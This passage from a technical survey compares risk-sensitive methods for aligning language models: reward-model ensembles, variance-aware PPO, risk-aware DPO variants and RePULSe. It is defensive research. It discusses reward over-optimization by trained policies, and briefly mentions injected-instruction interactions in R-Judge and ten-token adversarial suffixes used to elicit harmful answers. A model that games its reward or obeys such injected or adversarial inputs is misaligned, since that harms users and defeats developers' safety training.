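Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation across five LoRA ensemble members. In a summarization test with a gold model, training on the ensemble's mean led to clear over-optimization, and the penalty eliminated it. The evidence that the ensemble improved the estimates themselves is weaker. With Llama 2 7B as the base, the reward model's accuracy rose from 68.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 72.0% with the diverse ensemble. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell only from 0.515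 to 0.485, which is still very poor.

In a simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, an uncertainty estimate based on embeddings rose as the reward model's scores moved away from the gold scores. Disagreement among three smaller reward models was a less reliable sign of this gap, especially on summaries. The researchers then trained policies on real preferences and compared the policies' answers using GPT-4 and human labels.

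| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| PPO with acceptable answers | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 39.0% |
| Penalty from three smaller models | 43.0% | 30.5% | 77.0% | 20.0% |
| Penalty from a LoRA ensemble | 65.5% | 19.0% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| AdvPO without acceptable answers | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74.0% | 17.0% |

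On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage came from using the acceptable answers. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO used them too, and AdvPO beat a version of itself that didn't use them by 57 points. On dialogue, where the acceptable answers varied in quality, AdvPO's lead changed little when PPO used them too. The LoRA ensemble that had worked well for Zhai and colleagues did badly in both tests, so its benefits may depend on the setup.

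### Variance-aware PPO

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and discourages the policy from changing the probability of outputs with uncertain rewards. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply each output's KL term by the variance σ² of its reward. They give the best policy as

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

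They trained 80 policies with the variance-aware method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, 29% of the PPO policies scored no better than the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware policies. The average score was about the same for both methods (0.34 and 0.31), but scores varied much less among the variance-aware policies.

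In the other six combinations, the share fell from 18–48% to 6–41%. The noise in those tests was artificial, because the researchers drew the reward at random from a range of scores that a prompted language model gave for a text's aesthetic value.

The method also changes the overall strength of the KL penalty. Ordinary PPO had a KL weight of 1, so if the variance were typically above 1, the variance-aware policies would stay closer to the reference policy, and that alone could make their scores more consistent. A revised version of the 2024 paper avoids this problem by comparing policies within the same limits on KL divergence. The revision tests a related method, RAPO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides the result by the variance.

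| Share of policies no better than the reference policy, at the loosest KL limit | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 38% | 64% |
| PPO with 0.1 times the variance subtracted | 37% | 62% |
| RAPO | 25% | 5% |

The variance penalty had almost no effect in this test at any KL limit, whether the ensemble had 5, 10 or 20 heads. Caution may have been unusually valuable here because the reward models were poor. On average, each head agreed with only 58.6% of held-out human choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

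In both papers, the bad outcome is a training run that produces a policy with a low average score, rather than a good policy that occasionally produces a terrible output. Dividing by the variance could make the second problem worse. Suppose β is 0.5, a harmful output has a reward of −3, and all other outputs have a reward of 0 and a variance of 1. If the harmful output's variance is also 1, the formula multiplies its probability by 0.0025. If the reward models disagree about it and its variance is 4, the formula multiplies its probability by 0.22, which leaves it almost 90 times as common as it would be with a variance of 1.

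(The exact solution also subtracts a baseline from the reward, which changes 0.22 to 0.11, still over 40 times the probability without the disagreement.) Subtracting a standard deviation would instead suppress the uncertain output more. Staying close to the reference policy is unsafe where that policy is itself unsafe.

### Whether disagreement signals harm

All of these training experiments measured general quality, factual accuracy or aesthetic value. They show that uncertainty can indicate when a policy has started producing unfamiliar outputs, but these outputs need not be harmful. Because harm is rare, most of the heavily penalized outputs could be harmless even if they included every harmful output.

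Banerjee and colleagues' measurements on RewardBench provide a little indirect evidence. Raw variance was highest on safety prompts, but it was measured on the better answer, which is typically a refusal when the request is dangerous. A penalty on raw variance could therefore fall heavily on safe outputs. When the models compared the better answer with the worse one, they disagreed less on safety prompts than on ordinary chat.

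A direct test of whether disagreement predicts harm would compare outputs that people had labeled harmful or harmless, matched for average reward and distance from the training data. If disagreement still predicted harm, it would provide information that those two measures don't.

For harm, a developer could instead train an ensemble of cost models. Higher costs are worse, so a cautious developer would add a standard deviation to the mean or take the highest score. If five cost models score an output 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is only 0.3, but taking the highest score keeps the 0.9, which may be the one correct warning. Taking the highest score also keeps every false alarm, so five models that each flag 1% of harmless outputs would together flag 4.9% if their errors were independent.

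Using several cost models helps less when they miss the same harmful outputs. If five models each missed 10% of harmful outputs independently, all five would miss only one in 100,000. But even classifiers from different developers, such as Jev and Llama Guard 3, share many of their misses, and cost models with the same base model and training data may well share more.

### The cost in compute and exploration

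An ensemble of five separate reward models takes five times as much memory and computation to score each output as a single model. If its members also need different pretraining, the developer has to pretrain five language models, which is impractical for large models. A LoRA ensemble saves most of the memory, but every member still has to process every output.

Linear heads need only one pass through the base model. In Banerjee and colleagues' 2024 setup, ten heads on a shared base took 9.34 gigabytes of storage, versus about 90 for ten separate models. Training the first model took 51 hours on four graphics processors, and training the ten heads on the frozen base took 7 more, although for half as many steps. Zhang and colleagues' method adds even less computation, about 17 million multiplications per output with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs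 billions for every token.

Small ensembles save compute but give noisy variance estimates. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, ignoring uncertainty left a 3.4% risk of ending up below the reference policy. Dividing by a variance estimated from five models lowered that risk to 2.3%, but using only three models raised it to 5.2%.

A stronger penalty also discourages the policy from trying unfamiliar outputs. Zhai and colleagues found that their penalty lowered the reward model's score while the gold score rose. They suggest that the penalty limited exploration of both good and bad unfamiliar outputs, and warn that it may be too conservative about good answers close to the training data.

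Penalizing disagreement could make a model less helpful on the questions where safety matters most. Suppose a detailed answer to an unusual medical question has a mean reward of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 across the reward models, while a stock refusal has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the answer with 6 and the refusal with 6.7, so training favors the refusal. New human comparisons of such answers would reduce the uncertainty, but a policy that has learned to refuse will rarely produce the answers needed for those comparisons.

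## Risk-sensitive direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a language model on human comparisons without training a separate reward model or sampling new outputs. It is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. Researchers have published several risk-sensitive versions, but most limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy or how much it learns from doubtful comparisons. Few directly address how harmful the worst outputs are.

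### How comparisons train the policy

DPO starts from the exact solution of expected-reward training, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Both outputs in a pair share the same Z(x), so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO puts the remaining term into that formula and trains the policy as if it were a reward model:

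$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\rho),\qquad \rho=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The term β log(π/π_ref) is an output's implicit reward, and ρ is the preferred output's implicit reward minus the rejected output's. When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so every gap ρ is zero. A gap of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that people choose the preferred output. With β = 0.1, reaching that gap requires the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

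DPO can strongly suppress a rejected output, but its loss does not depend on where the lost probability goes. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO can keep lowering the probability of a rejected output that is already rare, which may make other outputs relatively more likely. Some of those may be harmful outputs that are not in the dataset.

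### Why CVaR does not fit the derivation

If training maximizes the CVaR of the reward, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ)), as the derivation of the hinge penalty showed. One can still recover the reward from the policy for outputs with rewards below the threshold η. Above η, every output has the same ratio of π to π_ref, however far its reward exceeds η.

A comparison between two outputs above η therefore provides no signal for training the policy. At α = 0.05, about 95% of the best policy's outputs are at or above η, so both outputs would be at or above it in about 90% of pairs drawn from that policy. Pairs with one output on each side of η are also a problem, because the Bradley-Terry formula needs the whole gap between the two rewards and the policy reflects only the part below η. A separate reward model could supply the rest, but DPO was designed to avoid using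 one.

A second obstacle is that CVaR depends on the worst outputs of the current policy, and DPO never samples from that policy. A dataset of 27,000 pairs contains 54,000 outputs, so if they were ordinary samples, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear about five times. Developers can add harmful outputs deliberately, as they do for safety datasets, but the share of harmful outputs then reflects their choices, and the worst 5% of the dataset can be very different from the worst 5% of the policy's outputs.

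### Ra-DPO and the next token

Ra-DPO, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applies the risk measure to tokens instead of whole outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, treat writing an answer as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. Their loss subtracts a correction from the usual gap ρ:

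$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\rho-\omega\beta\,[D(y_l)-D(y_w)]\big),\qquad D(y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

At each position in an output, D compares the two policies' probabilities for every possible next token z. The risk measure Φ summarizes these differences, and D sums the results over all positions. If Φ is the mean, D is a sum of ordinary KL divergences, and the method reduces to TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO. Ra-DPO uses CVaR or an exponential average for Φ.

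The first version of Ra-DPO sets the weight ω to 1. As a side effect, the policy in this version can lower the loss by drifting further from the reference policy along preferred outputs. The second version prevents this by treating D(y_w) as a constant during each update, and it also makes ω adjustable.

D doesn't include a harm score, so its tail consists of tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot, whether or not they lead to harm. The correction could therefore even work against safety training. Suppose at some point in a rejected answer, the reference policy has a 1% chance of choosing a token that leads to harm, and training cuts that chance to 0.001%. The logarithm in D is 6.9 for that token and about −0.01 for the others.

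| Choice of Φ | Value at this position |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 |
| Average of the highest 1% | 6.9 |
| Average of the lowest 99% | −0.01 |

Averaging the highest values would penalize removing the harmful token over 100 times as much as the mean does, while averaging the lowest values would ignore the removal. Zhang, Li and colleagues define their risk measures as concave, which fits an average of the lowest values, but they call CVaR convex when they discuss the loss, which fits an average of the highest. Their method could therefore make rare harm either harder or easier to remove than it is under the mean.

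The Ra-DPO experiments fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on movie reviews and Pythia, a family of small open models, on the HH-RLHF dialogues. They measured drift, as the sum of KL divergences over tokens, and reward accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred output has the higher implicit reward. Ra-DPO usually drifted less than TDPO, with similar or better accuracy. But the experiments don't settle whether Ra-DPO reduces tail risk, because reward accuracy counts an error on a pair with a dangerous answer the same as an error on a pair with a dull one.

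The paper also compares the Pythia models' answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate was 55.7% for the second version of Ra-DPO, 53.9% for the first, 53.0% and 52.2% for two versions of TDPO, and 44.7% for DPO. The paper identifies the opposing model as both a version of GPT-4 and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The Pythia model is far more plausible, since small Pythia models would be very unlikely to beat GPT-4 half the time. A win rate measures average quality and gives no information about rare harm.

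### Nested and static risk

Applying a risk measure at every token is different from applying it once to finished outputs. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) analyze both approaches in *RA-PbRL*, a theoretical study of learning from comparisons. A static risk measure is applied to the distribution of rewards for complete outputs. A nested one is computed backward from the end, replacing the average at each step with a risk measure of the values that could follow.

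The two can disagree even when two policies are equally likely to cause harm. For example, suppose 1% of each policy's outputs are harmful, with a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0. Under the first policy, the chance of harm is 1% after every opening token. Under the second, all harmful outputs start with the same token, which the policy chooses 10% of the time, and 10% of the outputs that start with it are harmful.

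| Measure of harm | Risk spread over all openings | Risk behind one opening |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.1 at both steps | 0.1 | 1 |

For the second policy, the worst 10% of continuations after the risky opening are all harmful, so that opening gets a value of 1. The risky opening makes up the worst 10% of openings, so the nested CVaR of the whole policy is also 1. Both policies harm users equally often and equally badly.

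Zhao and colleagues describe the general trade-off between nested and static measures. Nested measures are easier to compute step by step but hard to interpret, because they depend on more than the distribution of final rewards. Static measures are easy to interpret, but the best policy may depend on earlier steps. This is an obstacle for a robot that reacts only to its current position, but it matters much less for a language model, which already conditions each token on all the text before it.

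Nested risk also compounds across tokens. CVaR can multiply the weight of an outcome by up to 1/α at each step, so over 300 tokens the weight can grow by a factor of up to about 20 with α = 0.99, or nearly 5 million with α = 0.95. A tail fraction that seems mild for one token can make a nested objective extremely risk-averse over a long answer. Ra-DPO's final loss mostly avoids this because it adds the risks of single steps instead of multiplying their weights.

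### Helpfulness first, then safety

DPO can also maximize helpfulness with a harm penalty. For a fixed weight λ, the exact solution splits into two factors:

$$\pi^{*}\;\propto\;\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}.$$

The part in parentheses is, up to a constant, the policy trained on helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore run DPO first on helpfulness comparisons, then on harmlessness comparisons, with the first trained policy as the new reference and β/λ as the KL weight. SACPO (2024) uses this two-step approach. Primal-dual methods such as C-DPO (2024) instead adjust λ between rounds of DPO to meet a limit on average cost. Both approaches use expected costs, so under C-DPO's limit, very safe outputs can still offset harmful ones.

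Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA) keeps SACPO's two steps but uses a loss like Ra-DPO's in both. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the two steps recover the optimal policy for their objective. Their proof has a gap. With a KL penalty in both the objective and the safety limit, the exact solution divides the reward by (1 + λ)β, but the first training step divides it by β. At λ = 1, the two-step policy therefore gives the reward twice the influence it has in the exact solution.

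One version of RSA uses less compute by avoiding the search for λ. It trains one model for helpfulness and another with a large safety weight, then averages their parameters in proportions the developer chooses.

The main experiment fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to elicit harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that RSA best combined helpfulness and harmlessness, and that both RSA and SACPO outperformed Safe RLHF, whose model often refused or gave evasive answers.

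Neither comparison isolates the effect of risk aversion. The published Safe RLHF models were trained on different data with a different setup. SACPO is a better baseline because its settings were nearly the same as RSA's, but some of its sample answers suggest a malfunction. One answer from its parameter-averaged version ends in a long string of hashtags, and another in repeated copies of an unrelated grammar exercise. Part of RSA's advantage may come from avoiding such failures.

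The paper claims that RSA significantly suppresses low-probability, high-impact responses. It supports this with box plots for different kinds of harmful request, in which RSA's harmlessness scores vary less than those of the other methods. The smaller spread is encouraging, but each box covers only the middle half of the scores, and 83 prompts are too few to detect rare harm. If each prompt had one answer and none were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3.5%.

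A second experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had to recognize unsafe interactions in R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 recorded interactions. Some of the unsafe interactions contained injected instructions, and the table shows results for these attacks.

| Training | Unsafe interactions flagged | Safe interactions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 64.0% | 60.3% |
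| Ra-DPO with CVaR | 72.5% | 63.6% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 77.1% |
| RSA with an exponential average | 91.0% | 69.2% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 50.9% |

RSA with CVaR flagged almost as many unsafe interactions as SACPO, with far fewer false alarms. This is a clear improvement in detecting harm, but a model that detects harm in other systems' transcripts may still produce harmful responses itself.

### Doubtful comparisons

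DPO makes its largest updates on pairs where the policy disagrees most with the label. The strength of an update is proportional to σ(−ρ), which is about 0.05 when the policy strongly agrees with the label (ρ = 3) and 0.95 when it strongly disagrees (ρ = −3). This helps if the label is right, but if the annotator clicked on the wrong answer, a policy that strongly favored the right one gets a large update toward the error.

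Houliston and colleagues reduce this effect by using a separate reward model's uncertainty u about each output, estimated from an ensemble. Their simpler method subtracts u from the reward before deriving the DPO loss, which becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\rho+u_w-u_l\big).$$

If the preferred output has an uncertainty of 2 and the rejected one has none, the first update has a strength of 0.12 instead of 0.5. If these uncertainties are swapped, the strength rises to 0.88. When both outputs are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel and the pair has its usual influence, even if both uncertainties are large.

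That cancellation led them to a second method, which multiplies the reward by e^{−u/τ}, where u is the uncertainty and τ sets how quickly the factor shrinks as u grows. The resulting loss multiplies each output's implicit reward by e^{u/τ}, but their summary of related methods gives the factor as e^{−u/τ}. The table below shows why the difference matters, using two equally uncertain outputs for which e^{u/τ} is 2.

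| Loss for the pair | Strength of the first update (ρ = 0) | Strength at ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Subtracting the uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Multiplying implicit rewards by 2 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Multiplying implicit rewards by ½ | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Multiplying by 2, as in the derived loss, has the same effect as doubling β inside the loss for a doubtful pair. The first update is stronger, but the policy stops separating the two outputs sooner. Multiplying by ½ weakens the early updates but lets training continue for longer. Only with the larger factor does the policy end up closer to the reference policy. The derivation also leaves a term with Z(x) that cancels only if the two uncertainties are equal, and the published loss omits this term.

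Whether the subtraction method helps with rare harm depends on which answer is more uncertain. The method would push down more strongly on an unfamiliar harmful answer that was rejected, which is useful. But the reward models that Banerjee and colleagues studied had their highest variance on the better answers to safety prompts. If the same were true here, the method would slow the learning of safe answers whenever the rejected answers were less uncertain.

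Houliston and colleagues tested their methods with GPT-2 Medium on HH-RLHF. They report better overall performance than ordinary DPO and better answers to prompts whose original responses had uncertain rewards. These results support using the methods to protect against unreliable labels, but do not show whether severe failures became less common.

### Worst cases within the dataset

Distributionally robust versions of DPO are designed for cases where the training data differ from what the policy will meet in use. They minimize the highest average loss that reweighting the comparisons can produce. Without a limit on the weights, all the weight would go to the pair with the highest loss. If each pair's weight can rise to at most 1/α times its original value, this worst-case average is the CVaR of the loss over pairs.

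Other versions restrict the adversary differently. One limits the KL divergence between the reweighted data and the original data. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method, takes the worst case over groups of people, so that training does not neglect a minority whose preferences differ from the majority's. This could reduce harm to the minority if the data identify the group and include its objections.

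All these versions define the worst case over existing comparisons, and the loss measures how badly the policy orders each pair, regardless of how harmful the rejected output is. If a pair has a catastrophic rejected answer but the policy assigns 99% probability to the correct choice, the loss is only 0.01 and the pair falls outside the tail. A mislabeled pair about writing style can have a loss of 3. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the policy has learned the other 95% well, the worst 5% of pairs are mostly annotation errors, and a CVaR loss concentrates training on them.

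Information about severity has to come from outside the comparisons. Offset DPO, a 2024 method that Houliston and colleagues discuss, uses a reward model's scores to require a larger implicit reward gap for some pairs than for others. A developer could set this extra gap with a cost model so that the policy suppresses a dangerous answer more than a mildly rude one. With β = 0.1, raising the required gap by 1 lowers the rejected output's probability relative to the preferred one's by a further factor of about 22,000. This approach accounts for severity without a tail fraction, but it still works only on harmful outputs that are in the dataset or similar to them.

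## Sampling rare harmful outputs during training

An output with probability 1 in 10,000 appears in about 5% of batches of 512 samples, since 1 − 0.9999⁵¹² ≈ 0.05. The other 95% contain no direct information about it, whatever the objective. CVaR with α = 0.05 would train on the 26 worst outputs in each batch, but the rare one would usually not be among them. Some methods therefore deliberately generate or store bad outputs so that they appear more often in training than in use.

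### Why progress slows down

The shortage gets worse as training succeeds. Suppose a harmful output has probability p and a reward Δ below the average, and the policy can change the probability of each output independently. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples the output in proportion to p, so the expected update to its log-probability also shrinks with p:

$$\frac{d\ln p}{dt}=-\Delta\,p,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)}=\frac{1}{p(0)}+\Delta\,t .$$

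If halving a harmful output's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes 1,000 steps, the next halving takes 2,000 steps and the one after that 4,000. Reaching 1 in a million takes 99,000 steps in total. A harm penalty increases Δ and shortens every halving by the same factor, but each halving still takes twice as long as the last. In practice, outputs share parameters, so updates on similar outputs can speed up the decline.

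### The target distribution

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, introduced a method called RePULSe to keep that signal from fading. It trains a second language model, the learned proposal, to produce bad outputs that the policy might still give. The proposal aims at a target distribution:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma\, r(x,y)} .$$

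This target distribution is the exact solution for expected-reward training when the sign of the reward is reversed and the current policy is the reference. Suppose a harmful output occurs once in 10,000 samples and scores 5 points below all the others. It makes up 1.5% of the target distribution at γ = 1, 69% at γ = 2 and 99.7% at γ = 3. If two outputs have the same reward, the one the policy is more likely to produce has the higher probability in the target distribution.

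The researchers also tried a target containing only outputs below a fixed reward threshold, but it worked less well. They suspect the exponential target works better because it always favors lower-scoring samples, whereas the threshold target provides no signal until the proposal produces an output below the threshold.

### One training step

RePULSe repeats five operations:

1. The proposal q generates several outputs for each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
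2. A gradient update moves the proposal closer to the target distribution.
3. Each of these outputs gets an importance weight, π(y|x)·exp(−γr)/q(y|x). The method rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each prompt.
4. The policy generates its own outputs, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The policy's update raises its expected reward and lowers the log-probability of the proposal's outputs, in proportion to their weights.

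The direction of the policy's update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where b is the average reward of the other samples for that prompt and ω sets the strength of the added term. (The paper writes β for γ and α for ω.) If the proposal produces a harmful output that the policy would almost never give, that output gets a small importance weight unless its reward is extremely low.

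An earlier version also used rewards in the second term, raising the log-probability of outputs that scored above the average of the bad samples. If those samples had rewards of −5, −4 and −3, it made the output at −3 more likely. The policy quickly learned to give bad outputs that were not the very worst, so the final method lowers the probability of all the bad samples.

### The tail objective behind the update

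The added term is the gradient of a logarithm, so for each prompt RePULSe in effect maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]\;-\;\omega\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\gamma r}\big].$$

The second part has the same form as the worst-case reward Hahami and colleagues derived, but it applies to the spread of the policy's own outputs. RePULSe therefore has a tail objective as well as a new sampling method.

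With the threshold version of the target, the second part becomes ω times the logarithm of the probability of a bad output. The logarithm keeps the signal strong when bad outputs are rare, because reducing their probability from 0.1% to 0.01% counts as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%. Over 100,000 answers, the first change prevents 90 bad outputs and the second prevents 9,000. The objective therefore puts a lot of weight on prompts that are already fairly safe, which makes sense for catastrophic failures but less for mild ones.

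The weights also add up to 1 for a prompt with no harmful answers, so the added term lowers the probability of the worst harmless answers. In the paper's examples, the proposal produced harmful advice for harmful requests but often produced nonsense for ordinary questions, such as confused instructions for using a plunger.

### Why the proposal needs to cover many failures

Using the policy itself as the proposal would give the same update with unlimited samples. But with 512 samples per batch, 19 batches out of 20 would not contain the failure in the opening example, and the added term would act on harmless outputs instead. Training also makes the policy a worse proposal, because it lowers the probability of the outputs that the target weights more heavily.

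A separate proposal can fail by finding one kind of bad output and repeating it. Suppose the target π_bad consists of insults and dangerous instructions in equal shares, and the proposal q produces only insults. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would minimize KL(q‖π_bad), which is only 0.69 here. KL(π_bad‖q) is infinite because the proposal never produces the instructions, so RePULSe minimizes that divergence instead.

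Its training rule for the proposal builds on a contrastive method that Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues used to sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). A simpler rule had a feedback problem, because if all the proposal's samples for a prompt were identical, the update made that output even more likely. The contrastive rule subtracts a second term, which cancels the update in this case.

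*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) independently supports wide coverage. It found that training against fixed harmful targets exposes a model to failures that are too similar, and that more varied failures improved resistance to attacks. RePULSe's coverage is still limited because it estimates the divergence from the proposal's samples, so a kind of failure that the proposal never samples has no effect on the estimate.

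### A test with exact probabilities

The first experiment was small enough that the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. They trained DistilGPT2, a small 2019 model, to complete the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words.

PPO and REINFORCE reduced the probability of a bad output quickly at first and then hardly at all. The formula for p predicts this slowdown. RePULSe kept reducing the probability to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

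The equal rewards are weak evidence of text quality, because this experiment had no KL penalty. By the end, the policy typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor". The proposal was adding a mild vulgarity to the same words, which the exact probabilities did not include because it was not on the list. With a strong KL penalty, the policy wrote phrases such as "world leader", and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than a transformed-reward baseline at a similar return (reward minus the KL penalty).

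### The main experiments

The researchers then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and ones meant to elicit harm.

| Setting | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
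| KL weight | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test outputs per run | 5 for each of 10,000 prompts | 4 for each of 2,500 prompts |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

For each method, they plotted the average return against the share of bad outputs, with 95% confidence intervals, and connected the settings that no other setting beat on both measures. RePULSe had the best trade-off in the larger experiment, and in the smaller one it was better where bad outputs were rarest. Measuring CVaR instead of the share of bad outputs led to similar conclusions.

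The tails in that check were the worst 0.01% of outputs for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama. These are much smaller than the worst 10% that RAD's CVaR weights targeted, but they contain only about 5 and 30 outputs per training run, respectively. They were chosen to match the paper's reward thresholds, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at roughly those rates.

The paper also tested resistance to attack. An automated search added a ten-token suffix to ten harmful requests to elicit harmful answers. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 samples fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but ten prompts are too few for a precise comparison.

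### Comparison with a transformed reward

One baseline in these experiments, reward-transformed REINFORCE, is a direct test against a penalty. It trains on the policy's own samples with the reward

$$r'=r-\omega\,e^{-\gamma r}.$$

With ω = γ = 1, a reward of 5 stays almost the same, a reward of 0 becomes −1, and a reward of −5 becomes −153. The baseline comes from RePULSe's update, which equals REINFORCE with a penalty of ωe^(−γr)/Z(x) when the policy is its own proposal. The baseline omits Z(x), which is the average of e^(−γr) for that prompt.

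RePULSe's advantage over this penalty could therefore come from its learned proposal or from dividing by Z(x), which makes the penalty stronger on prompts where bad outputs are rarer. RePULSe also beat a baseline that used the same weighting but sampled from the policy instead of a learned proposal, which is good evidence that the learned proposal helped.

The methods also worked best at different values of γ, usually 5 to 30 for RePULSe and 0.3 to 1 for the transformed reward. At γ = 10, the transformed reward for an output with a reward of −5 would be about −e⁵⁰, which would overwhelm every other update. RePULSe can use such large values of γ because its weights add up to 1.

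In theory, no method can beat a well-chosen penalty on this test. The best possible trade-offs between return and the probability of bad outputs come from maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\,P(r<\eta)$$

for different values of λ, where η is the threshold for a bad output. That is expected-reward training with a fixed penalty on each bad output. RePULSe can only win by getting closer to this ideal in a limited amount of training.

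In early tests on SmolLM, such a threshold penalty did about as well as the exponential one. A penalty that started at −3 was better at reducing outputs below −5 than one that started at −5. The researchers suspect that the policy generalized from the milder failures, which it also samples more often.

The reward model scored helpfulness and harm together, and neither penalty used a separate harm score, so the experiments don't show how RePULSe compares with a penalty based on a good cost model.

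### Half as many updates

RePULSe samples from both the proposal and the policy at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples. The baselines made four passes over the prompts while RePULSe made two, so its policy received half as many updates. RePULSe's lead was larger when every method made two passes.

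The result depends on how much the baselines gain from their extra updates. The researchers chose relatively high KL weights so that training would nearly converge, and going from two passes to four improved the baselines only modestly. With lower KL weights, RePULSe after two passes could still beat the baselines after two passes, but it was far behind the baselines after four, so spending the same samples on ordinary training worked better. The researchers expect RePULSe to outperform the baselines again if training runs long enough, as it did in the two-token experiment.

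Larger and safer models could also make the proposal harder to train. In the smaller experiment, one pass draws about 100,000 outputs from the proposal. If the proposal starts as a copy of a policy that fails once in a million samples, the first pass would probably contain no failures. Outputs with slightly low rewards might lead it toward worse ones, but a model that either refuses or fully complies produces few intermediate outputs. A developer might instead start the proposal from a less safe copy, like those Angell and colleagues use to estimate harm rates, but the paper did not test this.

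### Storing and replaying failures

Saving rare failures and reusing them in training takes less compute than generating more outputs to find new ones. If a failure appears in one batch out of 20, a replay buffer can reuse it in the next 19. *Quark* (2022), an early method for reducing toxicity, stores outputs in a pool and sorts them into groups by reward. It trains the model on all of them, with each output preceded by its group's label, and then generates new text using the best group's label. This teaches the model what bad outputs look like without directly training it to avoid them. But if there are five equal groups, a severe failure gets the same label as everything else in the worst 20%.

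*Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to recover from the beginnings of its own unsafe reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a guard model checks the model's reasoning as the model writes it. If the guard flags two consecutive positions as unsafe, the method stores the unsafe beginning in a buffer for the model to practice on later. The buffer's contents keep changing as the model starts to fail in new ways.

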